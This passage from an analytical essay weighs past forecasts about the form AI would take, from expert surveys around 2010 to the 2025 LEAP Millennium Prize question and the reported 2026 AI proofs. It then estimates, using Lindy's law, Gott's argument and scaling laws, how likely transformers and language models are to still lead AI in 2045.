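Individual forecasts like these are remembered because somebody found them striking. Surveys are a better record, since the researchers wrote down everyone's answers before anyone knew the outcome. Three surveys from around 2010 included questions about the form AI would take.

*How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, a 2011 paper by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Most favoured an integrative approach over one centred on a particular technique. As a forecast of how AI would learn, this has been wrong so far, because the leading systems rely mainly on one technique, the training of large neural networks. It was more accurate about the system around the model, which now combines search, code and other tools. The respondents also doubted that massive funding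 would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Companies have since put enormous sums into a single approach, and it has produced the strongest AI to date.

In their 2011 *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a conference in Oxford how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a human brain. LLMs are neural networks, but no brain learns by predicting the next token in trillions of tokens of text, so people who expected a close resemblance and people who expected little could both count an LLM as confirming their forecast.

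Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the most informative of the three surveys in 2012 and 2013. They got 170 replies from four groups, including participants at an AGI conference and 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share choosing it |
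|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods still completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms | 29.0% |
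| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever do it | 17.8% |

Neural networks, hardware and datasets, which are central to today's AI, ranked fourth to sixth. Few respondents may have imagined them together. If people had made each choice independently, only about 5% would have ticked all three. People who ticked one were probably more likely to tick the others, so the true share could be much higher, up to 35.5%.

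Around the time of the survey, in the autumn of 2012, a deep neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but most respondents did not tick neural networks. The third who ticked unknown methods were right about the architecture, because nobody had yet invented the transformer, but they were wrong if they meant the training method, since researchers had been training networks by gradient descent for decades.

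The answers also differed widely between groups. Müller and Bostrom report that 46% of the AGI conference group chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the highly cited authors. So the 29% in the table depends mostly on how many people from each group replied.

### Doubters and believers since deep learning

Some of the doubt about deep learning has come from its own pioneers. In September 2017 Geoffrey Hinton told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, which he had helped to make popular, and that the field should probably throw it away and start again. Backpropagation works backwards through a network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, and gradient descent uses the results to adjust the weights. Part of Hinton's complaint was that children learn without large numbers of labelled examples.

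This was a forecast of a new learning principle, and nine years later the leading systems still use backpropagation. Developers got around the shortage of labels by training networks to predict the next token, a task for which the text itself contains the correct answers. Vaswani and colleagues had published the transformer three months before Hinton's interview. By 2023 Hinton was saying that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

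In 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen made the opposite forecast. He argued in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that once researchers have a network design that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train larger versions with more data and computation. He was right about the learning principle and, so far, mostly right about the architecture. That same year, someone asked on the forum LessWrong about AGI from deep learning "with small variations". Forecasts worded this way can be nearly impossible to prove wrong, because one judge could count written reasoning and months of reinforcement learning as small variations while another could count them as a different method.

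Believers in scaling also made more specific forecasts, and several failed. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws which implied that the best model size grows roughly as computation to the power 0.73. With a hundred times the computation, a developer should make the model about 29 times larger and train it on about 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent close to 0.5, which means making the model ten times larger and using ten times as much data. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. The mistake was about how to scale language models and did not undermine the approach itself, but it had already led developers to build several oversized models.

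Public forecasts about size went much further. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, told Wired in 2021 that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count, but A.X K2, a 2026 model, has less than 1% of Feldman's number. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas of DeepMind said that the game was over and the rest was about scale, though his idea of scale included better memory and new kinds of data. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, showed the limits of relying mainly on larger pretraining. OpenAI withdrew it from its developer interface within months and concentrated on models that reason before answering. The forecast that models would simply get bigger was a poor guide to the training objective, which changed a great deal.

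Critics did no better over the same period. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November and GPT-4 the following March, so the title was a very poor forecast of near-term progress. Marcus was more accurate about the systems built around models, since today's agents routinely use symbolic tools such as code interpreters and proof checkers.

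In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this. Within about a year, OpenAI's text-trained GPT-3.5 correctly answered a question about this example. One correct answer does not prove that text contains all of everyday physics, and the training data could have included discussions of LeCun's example. But because LeCun had said "never", a single model that had really learned the principle would refute him.

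### The Millennium Prize test

The best recent test comes from a survey whose respondents gave probabilities and explained them. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.

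| By | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the 60% figure for 2040 among the panel's main results.

In their explanations, most of the people who gave high probabilities thought that incremental improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially alongside human mathematicians and specialised tools such as Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that the LLM paradigm could not do it at all. Several called for "entirely new architectures", and some mentioned neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic. One expert thought that current AI could apply known techniques but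 not do creative mathematics, and that its new results would be very easy for top mathematicians.

A year after the survey closed, AI had solved one of the problems. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 8 September 2026), an internal model showed that, under the equations for fluid flow, a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 copies of the model working at once, with tools to run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Howlett describes the model as an LLM in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

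The Riemann hypothesis came next. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 it had still looked out of reach. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove it, though the attempt produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American's article on that result, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, said that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself.

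On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

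Claude is a large language model, as Yates (2026) also notes in a report on the announcement, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Neither company has disclosed its model's architecture, so we can't tell from the proofs whether transformers were enough. At the other levels, these systems look much like what the more confident panelists had described: an improved language model, a symbolic proof checker in the system around it and, for Riemann, a human expert. The proof checker partly supports the people who had wanted neurosymbolic systems, but Lean had existed for years without producing such a proof by itself.

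*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge credits both himself and Claude with the creative work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, so Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length *X*, it suggested a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

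The fluid-flow proof also drew on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities out of infinitely many layers of well-behaved solutions. Their force was not smooth enough to meet the prize rules, and OpenAI's agents overcame that obstacle. People arguably devised the approach in both cases, but the panelists' question allowed for assistance, and the remaining steps were far harder than "very easy for top working mathematicians".

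The result does not by itself make the 20% median a mistake, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But someone who had said 50% by 2030 gave the outcome five times the probability of someone who had said 10%, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by five to one. Many cautious forecasters gave low numbers partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which has nothing to do with the form of AI. By contrast, one counterexample refutes the claim that the LLM paradigm *cannot* do such work. Its defenders would have to argue that the models of late 2026 belong to another paradigm, and nothing public about them suggests a new learning principle.

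Forecasters remained cautious even after the first proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters in a later LEAP wave gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast for Riemann was in the 2040s in July and still around 2035 just before the announcement, though he notes that many users rarely update their numbers. Claude did even worse, giving a 0.05% chance for the following 40 days.

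### Patterns, and the trouble with famous examples

Several failed forecasts began with a correct observation. A one-layer perceptron can't compute "one or the other, but not both", early LLMs got simple physical questions wrong, and the models of 2025 had not produced any deep new mathematics. The forecasters went wrong by treating a limit of the current version as a limit of the whole approach. Supporters of an approach made the opposite mistake of assuming that what had just worked would keep working in the same way. XCON's success encouraged people to expect general intelligence from rules, and the success of larger models encouraged people to expect 100-trillion-parameter ones.

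Forecasts that named a general learning principle have also fared better than forecasts that described a complete machine. Turing and Branwen left most of the design open, and their forecasts have held up well so far. Lenat and the planners of the Fifth Generation specified much more, so they had many more ways to be wrong. This is a reason to be somewhat more confident that the leading systems of 2045 will learn by gradient descent than that they will predict tokens or use attention. Most of the wrong forecasts were also made when neural networks were already known. Researchers knew about them in 1969, 1984 and 2012, but each time many favored other methods. A successor to language models could likewise be a method that a few laboratories are working on now, with poor results.

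Any list of past forecasts depends heavily on who compiled it. The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By early September 2026 it had settled five, of which one was correct and four were too optimistic. Those four included Hinton's expectation that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A list made up of Hinton's prediction about backpropagation and those of Marcus and LeCun would suggest instead that experts are far too pessimistic.

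Forecasters can look much less accurate than they are if writers remember wrong forecasts more often than right ones. Suppose 1,000 people make forecasts and 300 are right. If writers remember half of the wrong forecasts, because they are funny, but only a tenth of the right ones, their list will have 350 wrong forecasts and 30 right ones. Readers of the list would conclude that forecasters are right about 8% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

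The Millennium question has this problem too, since it stands out because its result was so dramatic. In the same survey, LEAP asked which limitations most of its experts would still consider serious at the end of 2030. The median expert expected 55% of the panel to name metacognition, which includes knowing what one doesn't know, 50% each to name embodiment and the ability to generalise, and only 20% to name long-term memory. Some panelists again thought that the remaining limits would require new architectures, and they may still be right about some of them.

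Several of these forecasts also share an outcome, so there are fewer independent results than forecasts. Expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Cyc all failed largely because learning from data worked better than hand-written knowledge. Hinton, Marcus and LeCun were all surprised by the same rapid improvement in large neural networks. With brain emulation as a third case, seventy years of forecasts about AI's underlying learning principle have produced perhaps three separate outcomes, which is too few to calculate how often experts are right.

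## How long do AI designs usually last?

A forecaster who knew only how old the transformer is, and how long earlier designs led their fields, could estimate the chance that it will still lead in 2045. Statisticians call this estimate a prior, a starting probability that should be revised given better evidence. Researchers have changed AI's learning principle too rarely to provide much of a record, but they have replaced other parts of AI systems more often.

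### Five designs and their reigns

Expert systems, which followed hand-written rules, led commercial AI in the 1980s. Kernel methods later led in general-purpose classification. They classify a new example by its similarity to training examples. The best known, the support vector machine, draws the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published its standard form in 1995.

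Convolutional networks slide the same small filters over every part of an image, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are recurrent networks with gates that learn what to keep in memory and what to drop. Google researchers used them for translation in 2014. Four years later, Google's BERT, a transformer, outperformed LSTMs on a wide range of language tests.

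| Design and field | Invented | Took the lead | Lost the lead | Years in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, commercial AI | 1965 | 1980 (XCON starts work) | 1987 (market for AI workstations collapses) | 7 |
| Kernel methods, classification | 1992 | 1995 (Cortes and Vapnik) | 2012 (AlexNet) | 17 |
| Convolutional networks, vision | 1989 | 2012 (AlexNet) | 2020 (Google's Vision Transformer) | 8 |
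| LSTMs, language | 1997 | 2014 (translation) | 2018 (BERT) | 4 |
| Transformers, language | 2017 | 2018 (BERT) | Still leading | 8 so far |

All these dates involve judgement. Kernel methods shared their lead with methods based on decision trees, and convolutional networks are still widely used. The transformer's period of dominance might also end earlier if hybrids don't count as transformers.

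The four earlier designs led for nine years on average, and none came close to the 27 years that transformers would need to still lead in 2045. The five rows cover 44 years and four replacements, or one replacement every 11 years. If transformers face the same risk each year, their chance of still leading after another 19 years is *e*<sup>−19/11</sup>, or about 18%. Without the kernel methods, whose dates are the most doubtful, it would be about 12%.

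Convolutional networks took 23 years from their invention to lead their field and LSTMs took 17, but transformers took only about one (see the "Invented" column), so an idea's age is a poor guide to when it will take over.

### Lindy's law and Gott's argument

Another method estimates how much longer a design will last from its age alone. According to Lindy's law, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law after an anecdote about a New York delicatessen where people speculated about comedians' careers. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) connects it to an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott.

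Gott's argument starts from the idea that there is probably nothing special about the moment at which we happen to look. Suppose a design has lasted *a* years and will last *T* years in total. If we are looking at a random moment in its life, the fraction *a/T* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The design lasts at least *t* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *t*, which means that *a/T* is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*). A number picked evenly between 0 and 1 falls below any value *x* with probability *x*, so

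$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years})=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

A design therefore has a one-in-two chance of reaching twice its current age and a one-in-three chance of reaching three times its current age.

Gott first used this reasoning on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He gave even odds that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, which meant it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. He later used the method to predict, with 95% confidence, how much longer 44 Broadway plays would run. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted ranges. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the ranges were so wide. For a play that had run for one year, the prediction would be correct if it closed at any time from nine days to 39 years later.

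In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) shows that the simple derivation is flawed because its formula holds only for something whose age we don't know. Once we learn the age, we also have to use whatever we know about how long such things usually last. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its age, so Caves offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that each of the six dogs over ten would die before reaching twice its age. Gott declined the bets, all of which Caves would have won.

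According to Caves, the rule works as a prediction only if the prior probability density of a lifetime *T* falls off as 1/*T*². Ruling out lifetimes shorter than *a* then gives the formula back:

$$P(T>a+t\mid T>a)=\frac{\int_{a+t}^{\infty}T^{-2}\,dT}{\int_{a}^{\infty}T^{-2}\,dT}=\frac{1/(a+t)}{1/a}=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

This prior has no built-in time scale, so it suits someone who has no idea whether the thing they are predicting tends to last for days or for centuries. Dogs have a typical lifespan, and judging by the first table, AI designs may have one too. But we can estimate it much less reliably from four completed reigns than we can estimate a dog's lifespan from millions of dogs.

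Ord offers a justification that fits technology better. Suppose a design faces the same risk of replacement every year, but nobody knows how big the risk is. Each year it survives is evidence that the risk is low. If all levels of risk seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of survival soon comes very close to *a*/(*a* + *t*). The observer's estimate changes even though the design becomes no more robust. Ord also finds that, whatever the true pattern of lifetimes, someone who makes the estimate at every age will be too high as often as too low. The estimate can still be very inaccurate in individual cases, as it was with the dogs.

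### The same rule for 2045

The year 2045 is 19 years away, so *t* is 19. The value of *a* depends on which level of form the forecast is about.

| What has to survive | Level | Start | Calculation | Chance of lasting to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning before answering, learned from rewards | Training objective | 2024 | 2/21 | 10% |
| Pretraining on next tokens, then further training | Training objective | 2018 | 8/27 | 30% |
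| Transformer | Architecture | 2017 | 9/28 | 32% |
| Deep learning | Learning principle | 2012 | 14/33 | 42% |
| Networks trained by backpropagation | Learning principle | 1986 | 40/59 | 68% |

All five descriptions fit the leading systems of 2026, but their chances of still fitting in 2045 range from 10% to 68%. Broader and older descriptions have better chances. If the estimates in the last row and the transformer row are both right, there is about a 36% chance that the leading systems of 2045 will be networks trained by backpropagation with an architecture other than the transformer.

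The start dates are also disputable. Deep learning has a 46% chance if it began in 2010. The transformer has a 39% chance if we count its age from 2014, when attention was already in use for translation. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, but Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying method in 1970, and counting from then would raise its chance from 68% to 75%. Moving a start date by a few years changes the estimate a lot for a young design but very little for an old one.

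### "New Paradigms Won't Save You"

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used Lindy's law to dispute a common reason for not worrying about AI, that AGI must be a long way off because it needs a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become AGI and that a new paradigm is needed, but disputes that AGI must therefore be a long way off.

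Alexander lists the main discoveries that led to today's LLMs, including the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning at the time of answering (2024). He then asks how far back in this sequence the path to AGI would need to branch off. If AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, which was nine years old when he wrote, the median wait is nine more years. If it needs one as big as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years.

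If the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*), which reaches 25% when *t* is a third of *a*. So there is a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years and of a deep-learning-sized one within about five. Even if AGI needs a new paradigm, that paradigm could plausibly arrive around 2030.

Alexander also responds to two possible objections. Later discoveries may be harder to make, but the number of researchers has grown very quickly, which should at least roughly make up for this. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and a new design could use the computing power that already exists.

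This is a good argument against taking "needs a new paradigm" to mean "decades away". The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, though Alexander regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. An advance also doesn't have to replace the transformer, and the 2022 and 2024 discoveries on his list both work on top of it. If the next big advance does too, the transformer could still be leading in 2045, long after that advance arrives, so its chance of surviving until then would be higher than 32%.

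Readers who commented on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the rule's answer changes greatly depending on when it is applied. In 2007, forty years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of forty more years and only a 7% chance of an advance within three. By Alexander's dates, deep learning arrived in 2010. In 2011, the rule would have predicted the next advance within about a year. One reader also objected that the rule is a statistical argument based on a sample of one.

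Another reader found it odd that the predicted date keeps moving later. If transformers still lead in 2033, the rule will give them another 16 years. Someone replied with the example of a video-game player who keeps fighting monsters in the hope of a rare item. The longer the player goes without finding it, the rarer it probably is, and the longer the remaining wait is likely to be. The reader accepted this reasoning for cases of complete ignorance, but not for AI, where people know something about earlier advances.

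One reader therefore proposed using the gaps between the discoveries. On Alexander's dates, these are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, which average 14, and the latest discovery was only two years old. But the average depends almost entirely on the first gap, and the median is six years. The gaps also get shorter over time, either because the field is speeding up or because people remember recent advances in more detail than old ones.

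The most serious objection is about what counts as a paradigm. Readers noticed that the list omits backpropagation, as well as support vector machines and random forests, which were popular for years. One reader thought the transformer was only a clever improvement on recurrent networks. The list contains only the ancestors of today's LLMs, so it can show how often researchers add something important, but not how often a new design replaces the leading one. Other commenters expected the money and specialised chips now committed to LLMs to slow down any successor.

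Alexander doesn't claim the method is very precise. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion essay, presents Lindy's law as the default for people who treat AI as a black box, but says it is better to understand the process behind a trend. The essay dates the start of the scaling era to 2019, seven years before it was written, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

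### Measuring age in research effort

The calculations so far assume that researchers were as likely to find a better design in a year of the 1990s as in a year of the 2020s. This is hard to believe, since far more people now work on AI, with far more computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* argues that asteroid strikes are spread evenly over calendar time, but great playwrights over the people who have lived, and great inventions over technical and economic progress. Ord likewise notes that a version of Lindy's law can apply to quantities other than time.

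*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) also compared calendar years with other measures of time. It estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 from little more than the fact that decades of research had not yet produced it. Davidson's central estimate was 4% when he counted calendar years. It rose to 8% when he counted researcher-years and to 15% when he counted computation, because he expected both to grow quickly.

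For the transformer, let *A* be all the AI research effort since 2017, and suppose this total doubles every *d* years from now on. By 2045 it will have grown to 2<sup>19/*d*</sup>*A*. Putting effort in place of years in the formula gives

$$P(\text{transformers last to 2045})=\frac{A}{2^{19/d}A}=2^{-19/d}$$

If total research effort doubles every ten years, it will grow 3.7-fold by 2045, and the transformer's chance of lasting until then is 27%, close to the 32% estimated from calendar years. The chance falls to 7% if effort doubles every five years, and to about 1% if it doubles every three years, which would mean roughly eightyfold growth. AI systems that do research themselves could shorten the doubling time further.

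The estimate also depends on which research counts as effort. If the ten-year doubling describes all AI research since the field began, not just research since 2017, the transformer's chance of lasting is about 15%.

When effort grows this fast, a design's age hardly matters, because nearly all the effort in history is recent. If effort doubled every three years throughout, backpropagation would also have only about a 1% chance of lasting to 2045, despite its forty-year record. That record is some evidence against the effort rule with so short a doubling time. In 2012, when backpropagation was 26 years old, the calendar rule would have given it a 65% chance of lasting until 2026, while the effort rule with a three-year doubling would have given it 4%. Its survival therefore favours the calendar rule by about sixteen to one. But this is only one case, and an obvious one to pick because backpropagation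 survived.

The fast clock is probably wrong because it counts all research as a threat to the leading design. Much of the work since 2012 has improved networks trained by backpropagation, and much of the work since 2017 has improved transformers. Only work on rival designs should count as a threat, and nobody has a good measure of how much of that there is.

Davidson dealt with uncertainty about which clock to use by giving each some weight. Weighting calendar years, a ten-year doubling and a three-year doubling equally would give the transformer a 20% chance of still leading in 2045. Mostly discounting the three-year doubling because of backpropagation's record would bring the estimate closer to 30%, while the record of past designs suggested 18%. These figures are close partly because of the doubling times chosen for the average. A forecaster could reasonably start with a 15% to 30% chance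 that the transformer will still lead in 2045, and should move a long way from there on good evidence about transformers themselves. Caves gives similar advice about predicting how long things last, because current information is usually more useful than a carefully constructed prior.

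## Why might language models still lead in the 2040s?

The starting estimate is a 15% to 30% chance that the transformer will still lead in 2045. Supporters of language models think evidence about the models themselves should raise it. They argue that more computation reliably improves LLMs and that the supply of computation will keep growing. They also point out that the industry has built its chips, software and finances around LLMs and can copy most good ideas from rivals. If all of this stays true, developers in the 2040s will have little reason to switch. But the argument supports today's learning principle and training method more strongly than it supports the transformer architecture.

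### What more computation buys

Developers track pretraining by its loss, a measure of prediction error. At each position they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss before anyone pays for the training. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

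$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on limited data.

The original constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded its results too much. The corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

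$$L=1.8172+0.0815+0.0752\approx 1.974$$

If a developer uses a hundred times the computation to make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as many tokens, the two penalties shrink to 0.0366 and 0.0324, and the predicted loss is 1.886. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, while a perfect predictor would reach 16.2%.

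The hundredfold increase in computation cuts the avoidable part of the loss, which is everything above *E*, by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069, although the gain is only 1.3 percentage points. Under this formula, each halving of the avoidable loss takes about 49 times as much computation, so the returns diminish steadily without suddenly stopping.

Later work has mostly supported the formula's practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and still found that developers should increase model size and data together. *Skaling* (2026) found that the formula wrongly treats size and data as separate when they interact, and that adding one parameter cut extrapolation errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), such laws became influential because they hold over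 many orders of magnitude, which lets developers predict a large model's performance from small ones. But the largest models in DeepMind's fit had about 16 billion parameters, so applying the formula to the 2040s is a very long extrapolation.

### Why lower loss need not mean a given ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can barely change even when a model improves greatly at what matters most. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and a model goes from almost never predicting those tokens to nearly always predicting them, which reduces their loss from 5 to 0.1. The average loss falls by only about 0.0005, which is under 1% of the fall in the example above and too small to notice on a loss curve.

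Small, gradual gains in reliability can also look to users like sudden new abilities. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time.

Attempts to predict abilities directly have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as pretraining loss falls. After a suitable transformation, a linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it gets better.

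In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two versions of the claim that scaling works. The weak version is that error falls as computation grows, which experiments can test. The strong version adds that new abilities emerge as error falls. They consider the strong version unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. That seems right about the general claim, but forecasters can still test it one ability at a time, and over the past few years those who bet on new abilities have done well. For the 2040s, the formula supports a forecast of better prediction, but a forecast that scaled LLMs will learn a particular missing skill needs separate evidence.

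### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since 2024, reinforcement learning (RL) and test-time compute have contributed more to progress than pretraining. Both keep the same learning principle and usually the same architecture, but RL changes the training objective. Success at scaling RL is therefore evidence for language models broadly defined, not for next-token prediction alone.

The most careful public experiments on RL come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of computation on advanced graphics chips (GPUs). They found that a model's success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

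$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate before RL, and *R<sub>C</sub>* is the rate after an amount *C* of training computation. *A* is the ceiling on the success rate, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the computation that gives half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub> gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so the last tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

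Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. They also found that using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and that larger models had higher ceilings. A developer who reaches a plateau can therefore often get past it by changing the training method or the base model, rather than by running the same training for longer.

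Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found signs that reinforcement learning both teaches models new ways to reason and helps them choose better among the ones they already have. They trained two mid-sized open models on mathematics problems. After training, one of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, used fewer distinct strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. This doesn't prove that those strategies were new, since the original model might have used them if given more attempts.

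In most comparisons, training improved the model's results with one attempt but reduced the number of problems it solved with 1,024 attempts. On one planning task that the Qwen model had nearly always failed, it improved on both measures, and its success with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The effects beyond mathematics were uneven, and the same training data often improved one model and worsened the other. These were short runs on models of 12 and 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the leading laboratories' much larger runs, but they suggest that success in mathematics won't automatically spread to everything else.

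Frontier models have improved faster than even optimists expected. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours last updated in October 2026, reports its author's August 2025 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026. The length of software tasks that models can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since.

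Some of this acceleration can't happen again. RL used a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024, so developers could increase it enormously without building more data centres. RL now uses most of the total, as 80,000 Hours points out, so it can grow only about as fast as the total does.

Giving models more test-time compute has also kept improving their results, though each gain takes more compute than the last. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, in which accuracy on a mathematics contest rises smoothly with thinking time. The time axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much thinking time as the one before. The models that settled the Navier–Stokes problem wrote more than 100 billion tokens, which 80,000 Hours compares to a thousand years of human thought.

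Long reasoning is a reason to expect LLMs to last, because it lets an existing design solve much harder problems. But it also gives developers a stronger motive to replace the transformer, since they pay for the extra computation with every answer. A new architecture that reasoned equally well at a tenth of the cost would save a laboratory far more money today than in 2022, when chatbots wrote short replies.

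### Spending cannot keep up the pace

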